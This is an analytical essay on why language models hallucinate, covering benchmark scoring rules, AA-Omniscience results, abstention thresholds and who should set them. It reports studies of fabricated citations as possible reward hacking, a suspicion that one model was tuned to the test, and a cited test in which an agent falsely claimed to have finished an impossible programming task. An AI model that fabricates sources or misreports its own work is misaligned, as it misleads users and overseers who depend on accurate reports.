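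A supporter of open rubrics could plausibly reply that poor results are the reason to introduce them, since nobody expects students to do well under an unfamiliar marking scheme and developers improve what the leaderboards measure. But *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule provides an incentive without ensuring that the model can estimate its chance of being right. Training on the rule may not be enough either. When Moon trained one model to follow stated thresholds, it did not follow new ones consistently. A version trained on four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still failed the test Moon had set in advance.

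Another option is to keep the threshold outside the model, with software that estimates the chance that an answer is right and withholds it if the estimate is too low. Raising the threshold then always makes the check stricter, but the estimates still have to be good. When Moon adjusted the estimator on one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than giving the model the option to answer "I abstain".

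### From tests to training

Benchmarks can encourage guessing in two ways. Developers may choose between versions of a model by their accuracy, and so discard the more cautious ones. Or they may train a model directly on a benchmark's questions and scores. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* gives GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example of the second. Developers use it for training as well as testing, and a response without the right number scores zero, so the training never rewards a model for saying it doesn't know. Changing a public leaderboard would affect training only where developers reuse the benchmark in this way.

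Showing that rewards cause invented citations is harder. Naboulsi looked for evidence in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) by comparing twelve open models at successive stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. The 900 questions covered American case law, science and medicine, and for a third of them no correct citation existed.

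Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in the post-trained models, but not in the three base models in the original set. The lawyer made a similar request when she asked for precedents. Naboulsi also trained a simple program to rank answers by the surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

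But the study's main prediction failed. If reward was the cause, Naboulsi expected post-training to increase fabrication most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Another, simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so a model asked for citations produces some. Naboulsi answers the title's question with "possibly, but not proven", and a proper test would have to change the reward during training. The 56.7% figure may also be too high, because the program that checked the citations sometimes failed to confirm real works.

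The incentive account is stronger as a criticism of tests than as an explanation of why chatbots hallucinate. The algebra shows that scoring by accuracy rewards guessing. Nobody has measured how much of the hallucination in current chatbots results from this, or how much would remain under better scoring.

### What "socio-technical" means here

Kalai and colleagues call their remedy "socio-technical" because it depends on the influential leaderboards adopting it. This is a coordination problem. A company that makes its model more cautious while its rivals do not will fall in the rankings, even if every company would prefer rankings that rewarded caution.

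This departs from the view of hallucination as an ordinary defect, because a fix can exist and go unused when it lowers scores on the usual tests. More research on fixes would not solve that problem.

Still, only the people who build and rank models have to change, and what they have to change is a professional norm about scoring. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want legal duties and a public say in how models treat disputed questions, and Li, Yi and Chen want tests for one-sidedness and manipulation. Open rubrics provide none of these. Even if every leaderboard adopted them, Holmen would still need a remedy for the story that he had murdered his sons, and a chatbot that listed only the cases favourable to the lawyer's client would still receive full marks.

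The two meanings are compatible, but OpenAI's researchers did not concede the critics' case by using the word. In Nature they describe hallucination as an incentive problem, and engineers could do everything they propose if they agreed to.

### Whether the architecture makes better tests useless

Some critics think the incentive account is not technical enough. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the design behind most current language models. On their account, a transformer represents associations between words, not facts about the world, must always produce some continuation, and cannot detect when it lacks knowledge. They argue that better scoring might change the style of its answers but could not give it a basis for deciding when to abstain. They recommend an outside program, the Licensing Oracle, which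 checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail, and they report that it prevented all false answers in their experiments.

A transformer always produces a continuation, but that continuation can be "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov accept this and reply that such abstention is only another learned pattern. They may be right, but the lawyer needs the pattern to appear at the right moments, and an experiment can measure whether it does. When researchers grouped Gemma 3 27B's answers by confidence, confidence and error rate had a correlation of −0.97, and the model abstained more when its confidence was low. A model can apparently have a useful signal of when it is likely to be wrong without having anything like human self-knowledge.

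The disagreement is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Kalai and his co-authors attribute the origin of hallucination to pretraining and only its persistence to tests. An outside check like the Licensing Oracle would have caught *Marlow*, but a vendor that added one would lower its product's accuracy score whenever the check blocked a lucky guess. Open rubrics are supposed to fix that problem.

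### Users, employers and customers

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model must be before it answers. A lawyer asking a chatbot for a case on spoiled freight, for example, is unlikely to add that it should answer only if it is 90% sure. Tests that don't state their scoring rules therefore have the advantage of resembling ordinary use. A model could score perfectly on tests that state the penalty for wrong answers and go back to guessing when no penalty is mentioned.

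The best answer to this is that the vendor can state the threshold for the user, in the standing instructions a product sends to the model with every question. Tests with stated rubrics would show whether the model can follow such instructions. Tests without stated rubrics could also check whether a model, without being told, treats a wrong figure for a lift's capacity as worse than a wrong acronym. The researchers like this idea but concede that such harms are hard to assess.

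Another difficulty is that real answers are seldom simply right, wrong or "I don't know". A page of legal analysis may contain one false citation among ten good ones, and a reply such as "sometime in autumn" is neither a full answer nor an abstention. The preprint counts any answer with at least one falsehood as an error, but acknowledges that degrees of error would be more natural.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they did the work, while the fourth, Vempala, at Georgia Tech, declared no competing interests. Blaming shared benchmarks is convenient for a company that trains its own models and could reward abstention without anyone's permission. But most of the argument can be checked independently, since the algebra, the benchmarks' scoring rules and the code for the experiment are all public. Moon, an independent researcher, found that all twelve small models also scored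 below zero at a threshold of 0.75. The claim that accuracy scores lead companies to reject safer models deserves more suspicion, because the article gives no example of a laboratory doing this, even though insiders are well placed to document it.

The commercial objection is probably the most serious. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, the academic Wei Xing argues that people want confident answers and would not put up with a chatbot that kept saying it didn't know. He adds that estimating confidence takes extra computation. The check in the Nature experiment, for instance, runs the model three times per question instead of once. Cheaper chips would reduce the expense, but a careful answer would still cost more than a quick guess. If he is right, a company might use one configuration to top a reformed leaderboard and sell customers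 a different one.

There is some evidence against Xing's objection. OpenAI released GPT-5 mini, without running the model three times, even though it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions and was less accurate on that test than o4-mini. Some customers also have good reason to buy a more cautious product, such as a law firm that has paid a penalty for citing an invented case. The objection is strongest for free consumer chatbots, whose users may never find out that an answer was wrong and so cannot punish the company for it.

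### How far benchmarks have changed

By late 2026, none of the ten surveyed benchmarks appeared to have made an open rubric its main score. Other evaluations came closer. The "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and his co-authors think this is arguably better than plain accuracy, though not right for every use, and also suggest stating the rule in the question. AA-Omniscience, a newer test of factual knowledge, also penalises wrong answers.

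*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) comes closer to the proposal, because it uses existing tests and tells the models about the penalty. It rescored 31 models on questions from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA under several marking schemes borrowed from education. Under one of these, negative marking with an option to abstain, the rankings stayed close to those for plain accuracy, and the GPT-5 models rarely abstained. A different scheme, which let a model try again after a wrong answer, best matched users' votes on LLM Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. That gives companies a commercial reason to improve self-correction, but no obvious one to improve abstention.

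However, the small change in rankings is weak evidence against error penalties, because the penalty was mild. The researchers set it so that a random guess would score zero on average. On a question with four options, a wrong answer lost a third of a point. A model therefore scored better on average by answering whenever it was more than 25% sure, so a chatbot that was 60% sure of *Marlow* would have cited it.

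## Models that decline to answer, and who decides when they should

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares commercial models, released a test called AA-Omniscience in November 2025. It deducts a full point for each wrong answer, a heavier penalty than the one in *Check The Scoreboard*.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 questions covering 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. One question is which 2020 Privy Council case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. The models have no search tool or documents. The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how many points a wrong answer loses, so the rubric is only partly open.

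Another language model sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. Artificial Analysis then reports three figures:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The net score uses an error penalty of L = 1, like Anthropic's score for Claude Opus 4.6. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them.

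In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, and a hallucination rate of about 86%. That doesn't mean 86% of its answers were false. It failed to give the right answer to 43% of the questions, and 86% of 43% is about 37%, so it answered roughly 37 questions in every 100 wrongly. The net score should then be 57 − 37 = 20, which is the figure in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. (The article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives the hallucination rate for the model's second-highest reasoning setting and the accuracy for its highest, but the net score shows that the mismatch hardly matters.)

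A low hallucination rate can also be misleading, because a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. In September 2026, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the test, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

### Knowledge and guessing

When the test appeared, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Ten months later, the best net score was 44.

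The table gives percentages for five models on the original version of the test. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* reports the accuracy and hallucination rate for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, and the other figures for those two models are calculated from these.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 5 |
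| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 51 | 7 | 42 | 15 | 44 |

Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-6 Astra had nearly the same hallucination rate, but Astra gave far fewer wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly. (*Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, from Engadget, puts Astra's rate at 54%, which would lower its net score by about a point.) GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave 15 more wrong answers per 100 questions.

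The clearest comparison is between two Google models, Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) reported in December that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors from memory than its predecessor on the FACTS test, where it rarely declined a question. It also guessed freely on AA-Omniscience, with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In figures that Artificial Analysis published in March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same accuracy, 55% against 56%, but a hallucination rate of 50%. Wrong answers fell from about 39 per 100 questions to 22. Abstaining may still have lost the newer model some lucky guesses, which would not show in its accuracy if it also knew more.

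New models do not always guess less. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the test, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and leaves out ones that had become too easy. That omission alone lowers most models' scores, so scores from the two versions shouldn't be compared. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% at its launch and 4% on version 1.1, and the change of questions may account for the whole difference.

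On 1 November, Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, a later Google model, had a rate of 11% and the best net score, 54, so it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, so it answered about 22% wrongly. Argon better fits the description of the model least likely to hallucinate, which Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) gave to Carbon.

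Argon's restraint also limits how many questions it answers correctly. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have been 46 or lower, and with a hallucination rate of 4% this puts its accuracy at about 49% at most. It gave no right answer to at least half of the questions, although it gave wrong answers to only two to four in every 100. By mid-November a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the overall ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, so the order on this test may also have changed.

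### Why Argon guesses so little

Google has said little about this. *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the blogger thezvi, reports that hallucinations are down but doesn't explain why. It says that Google's 14-page model card for Argon lists hallucination among the model's general limitations. Google may have rewarded Argon for declining to answer during training, or Argon may compare several attempts before it answers, as the check in the Nature experiment did. Tom's Hardware reports that Argon uses about 62,000 output tokens per task across Artificial Analysis's full set of tests, compared with 27,000 for Astra. That would fit a model that checks its work, but most of those tasks don't involve recalling facts.

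It is also possible that Google tuned Argon to do well on tests. According to Tom's Hardware, two of Bloomberg's sources suspected this of the model in general. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, and across 86 models the net scores on the two sets were almost identical (a correlation of 0.991). So memorising the published questions probably doesn't explain much. However, this comparison could not detect a model trained to abstain whenever a prompt resembles the one used in this test, because the private questions come with the same prompt.

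### What a test of memory leaves out

The questions in AA-Omniscience require a name, a date or a number from memory, while the lawyer with *Marlow* would expect a chatbot to search, read long judgments and write several pages. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

Search changes the kind of error as well as the number. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test from early 2026 with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each followed by two more from a simulated user. Claude Opus 4.5, now an old model, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the share of references that failed a check from 38.6% to 7%. But in 29.5% of cases with search, the source did not support what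 the model had attributed to it. For the lawyer, search removes most invented cases like *Marlow* but leaves many real warehouse cases that the chatbot describes as carrier cases. She could not tell from a 4% hallucination rate on memory questions how often the chatbot would misdescribe a real case.

Agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, can also make false statements about their own work. Tests that ask factual questions would not reveal this. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* cites a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

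One Artificial Analysis test gives agents 120 private legal tasks, and a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains a single material hallucination. In another of the company's tests, a false statement lowers the score by one point. Both penalties are reasonable, since a client can ignore a wrong answer in a quiz more easily than a false claim in a contract.

### Two uses of the same models

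Kalai and colleagues grant that the harm an error does depends on the context, as in their example of the acronym and the lift. A wrong acronym may waste a minute of someone's time, but a wrong capacity for a lift could get people killed. An open rubric can state a different penalty for each error, but somebody still has to decide what the penalties should be.

Argon and Astra tied on net score in the original test, so comparing them shows how much this decision matters. Suppose the lawyer wants leads on spoiled freight and will look up every case before using it. A false lead wastes three minutes and a good one saves twelve, so L = 3/12 = 0.25. Now suppose a council runs an automatic telephone line that gives tenants the deadline for appealing against an eviction. Nobody checks the answers. A tenant who hears "I don't know" can ring an adviser, but one who gets a wrong date may lose her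 home. The council decides that one wrong date is as bad as nine right ones are good, so L = 9.

If the models performed in these uses as they did on the test, their scores per 100 questions would be:

| Penalty L | Threshold t | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (leads for the lawyer) | 0.2 | 58 | 49 |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience) | 0.5 | 44 | 44 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 6 | 29 |
| 9 (eviction deadlines) | 0.9 | −107 | −15 |

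The lawyer should choose Astra. The council should choose neither, because both would score worse than a recorded message giving the adviser's number, which would score zero. Argon comes closer, but it was right only about 87% of the time when it answered, and the council needs 90%. A model connected to the tribunal's own rules would no doubt do much better.

An engineer can calculate every score in the table and tell the council what it would cost to build a model that is right 95% of the time when it answers. But she can't calculate the figure of nine, because it depends on how much a lost home matters compared with the convenience of everyone who gets a correct date immediately. More data about the model would not settle that comparison.

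Economists often put a price on losses of this kind, so a supporter of the engineering view might say that the nine is a fact too. A survey of tenants could improve the estimate, but the council would still have to decide whose losses to count and whether to give extra weight to people who are already poor.

Test designers also make such choices. Jackson and colleagues set the penalty L at 1 and mention that a later version could use 0.5. With a penalty of 0.5, Astra would have beaten Argon by about 6 points. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the post that announced the test, says that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts that may fail are useful in programming. This is presumably because a programmer finds out quickly when code doesn't run.

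Sometimes nobody seems to have chosen the threshold. In the company's overall index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and a tenth wrong, an extra guess improves its expected score only when the guess is more than about 56% likely to be right. For a model that gets 70% right and a tenth wrong, the figure is about 79%, because the same number of errors is a larger share of the questions it doesn't get right. A developer who trained a model to do well on the index would therefore be aiming at a threshold that rises as the model learns more, which is an odd policy for a model that a tenant or a lawyer relies on.

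### The developers' own rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave, and both documents cover uncertainty.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a confident right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong answer. As a rule of thumb, a model should mention uncertainty that would or should affect what the user does, and do so more readily when the stakes are high.

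The ranking places declining to answer above answering wrongly, which implies that the penalty L is above zero but doesn't determine its size. A penalty of 0.01 would fit the ranking, and so would one of 99, though the corresponding thresholds are about 1% and 99%. The advice about high stakes indicates which way the model should move, but not how far.

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, but also to avoid needless caveats, and it treats unhelpful answers as having a real downside. Calibration doesn't determine how confident a model must be before it answers. A perfectly calibrated model could answer whenever it was 20% sure, as long as it made that clear.

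Both companies therefore leave the model to judge how much caution a situation calls for. That is probably better than one numerical threshold for every conversation, but it makes the policy hard for outsiders to check. When Fable 5.1 did not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer about two thirds of the time instead of declining, although the prompt stated that admitting ignorance was better. Whether this breaches Anthropic's rules depends partly on how confident the model was in those answers, which is hard to tell because the test asked for answers without explanations.

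Both documents also allow for a useful hedge, which AA-Omniscience barely rewards. Jackson and colleagues' instructions to the grading model include a question about who first proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment. The right answer is Carl Ginet. If a model replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the reply counts as not attempted and earns nothing. The lawyer would be glad of a reply like that, because she would know she had to check and could find the answer in a few minutes by looking up two names.

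### Who should set the threshold

The developer has the best claim to set the default threshold for answering, because only the developer can train a model to abstain at all and most people never change a default. But the developer sells the same model for uses as different as acronyms and lifts, and if Xing is right that customers want confident answers, it has a commercial reason to set the threshold too low.

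The organisation that builds a product on the model, often called the deployer, knows what the product is for. The council knows that its telephone line deals with evictions, which the developer may never find out. But the council may set the threshold for its own convenience. Each "I don't know" sends a tenant to an adviser whom the council pays, while the tenant bears most of the harm from a wrong date.

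One argument for letting the user choose is that she knows what she will do with the answer. The lawyer may want every possible lead in the morning, when she has time to check, and only solid authority an hour before the deadline. Neither the developer nor the vendor can tell which she wants unless she says so. Letting her choose works best when an error would harm only her. In *Marlow*, opposing counsel also lost an afternoon and her client's case suffered. People also tend to rely too much on confident answers, so a user may choose a threshold that she would regret if she saw the results.

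Professions already set standards for work whose errors can harm clients and patients. A bar association could require any tool its members use for citations to find the judgment in a database or return nothing. Lawyers understand the harm better than a developer does, but they also have an interest in keeping out cheap competitors. They could demand so much caution that a chatbot would be useless to someone like Miller, who represented himself and may have no help other than its uncertain answers.

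Regulators have the strongest case to decide when a falsehood harms someone who never chose the product, such as Holmen, because none of the other parties has much reason to consider his losses. But a single legal threshold for declining would be far too strict for questions about acronyms or far too lax for questions about lifts. Requiring vendors to publish their error rates would help the council more if the rule covered each main use separately and included how often the product declines to answer.

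These claims conflict less than they seem to because they cover different errors. It seems reasonable to let users lower the threshold when a mistake would harm only them, and to let professions or regulators make the final decision on a minimum when it would harm other people. The developer would have to build a model that follows whatever threshold it is given, which the models in Moon's study could not do.

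### Smoke alarms and medicines

Engineers can reply that none of this sets hallucination apart, since smoke alarms involve a similar trade-off and people don't conclude that smoke detection is a social problem rather than a technical one. A sensitive alarm goes off when someone burns toast, and a less sensitive one may miss a slow fire. Engineers can measure how many false alarms each setting produces and how many fires it misses, but they can't determine from those measurements how many false alarms are acceptable to save a life. Standards committees that include firefighters and manufacturers decide that.

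The reply's logic is right, because if a value judgement about acceptable error made a fault non-technical, no product would have technical faults. Anyone who wants to treat hallucination differently needs another reason.

One possible explanation is that a smoke alarm has a single job, while a chatbot answers questions about acronyms, lifts and evictions, so a committee could not choose one setting for all of them. But medicines pose a similar difficulty, and regulators deal with it by approving a drug for particular conditions, since patients will accept side effects from a cancer treatment that they would not accept from a headache pill.

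A company can also change how readily its chatbot guesses without anyone outside the company agreeing to it. When Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8, the hallucination rate on the same test rose by 14 points. A law firm that had tested its software with the older model and then switched would have had a product that guessed more, and the firm might not have known. A manufacturer that changed the sensitivity of a certified smoke alarm would normally have to get it tested again. This difference comes from the rules for the two products, and legislators could write similar rules for chatbots.
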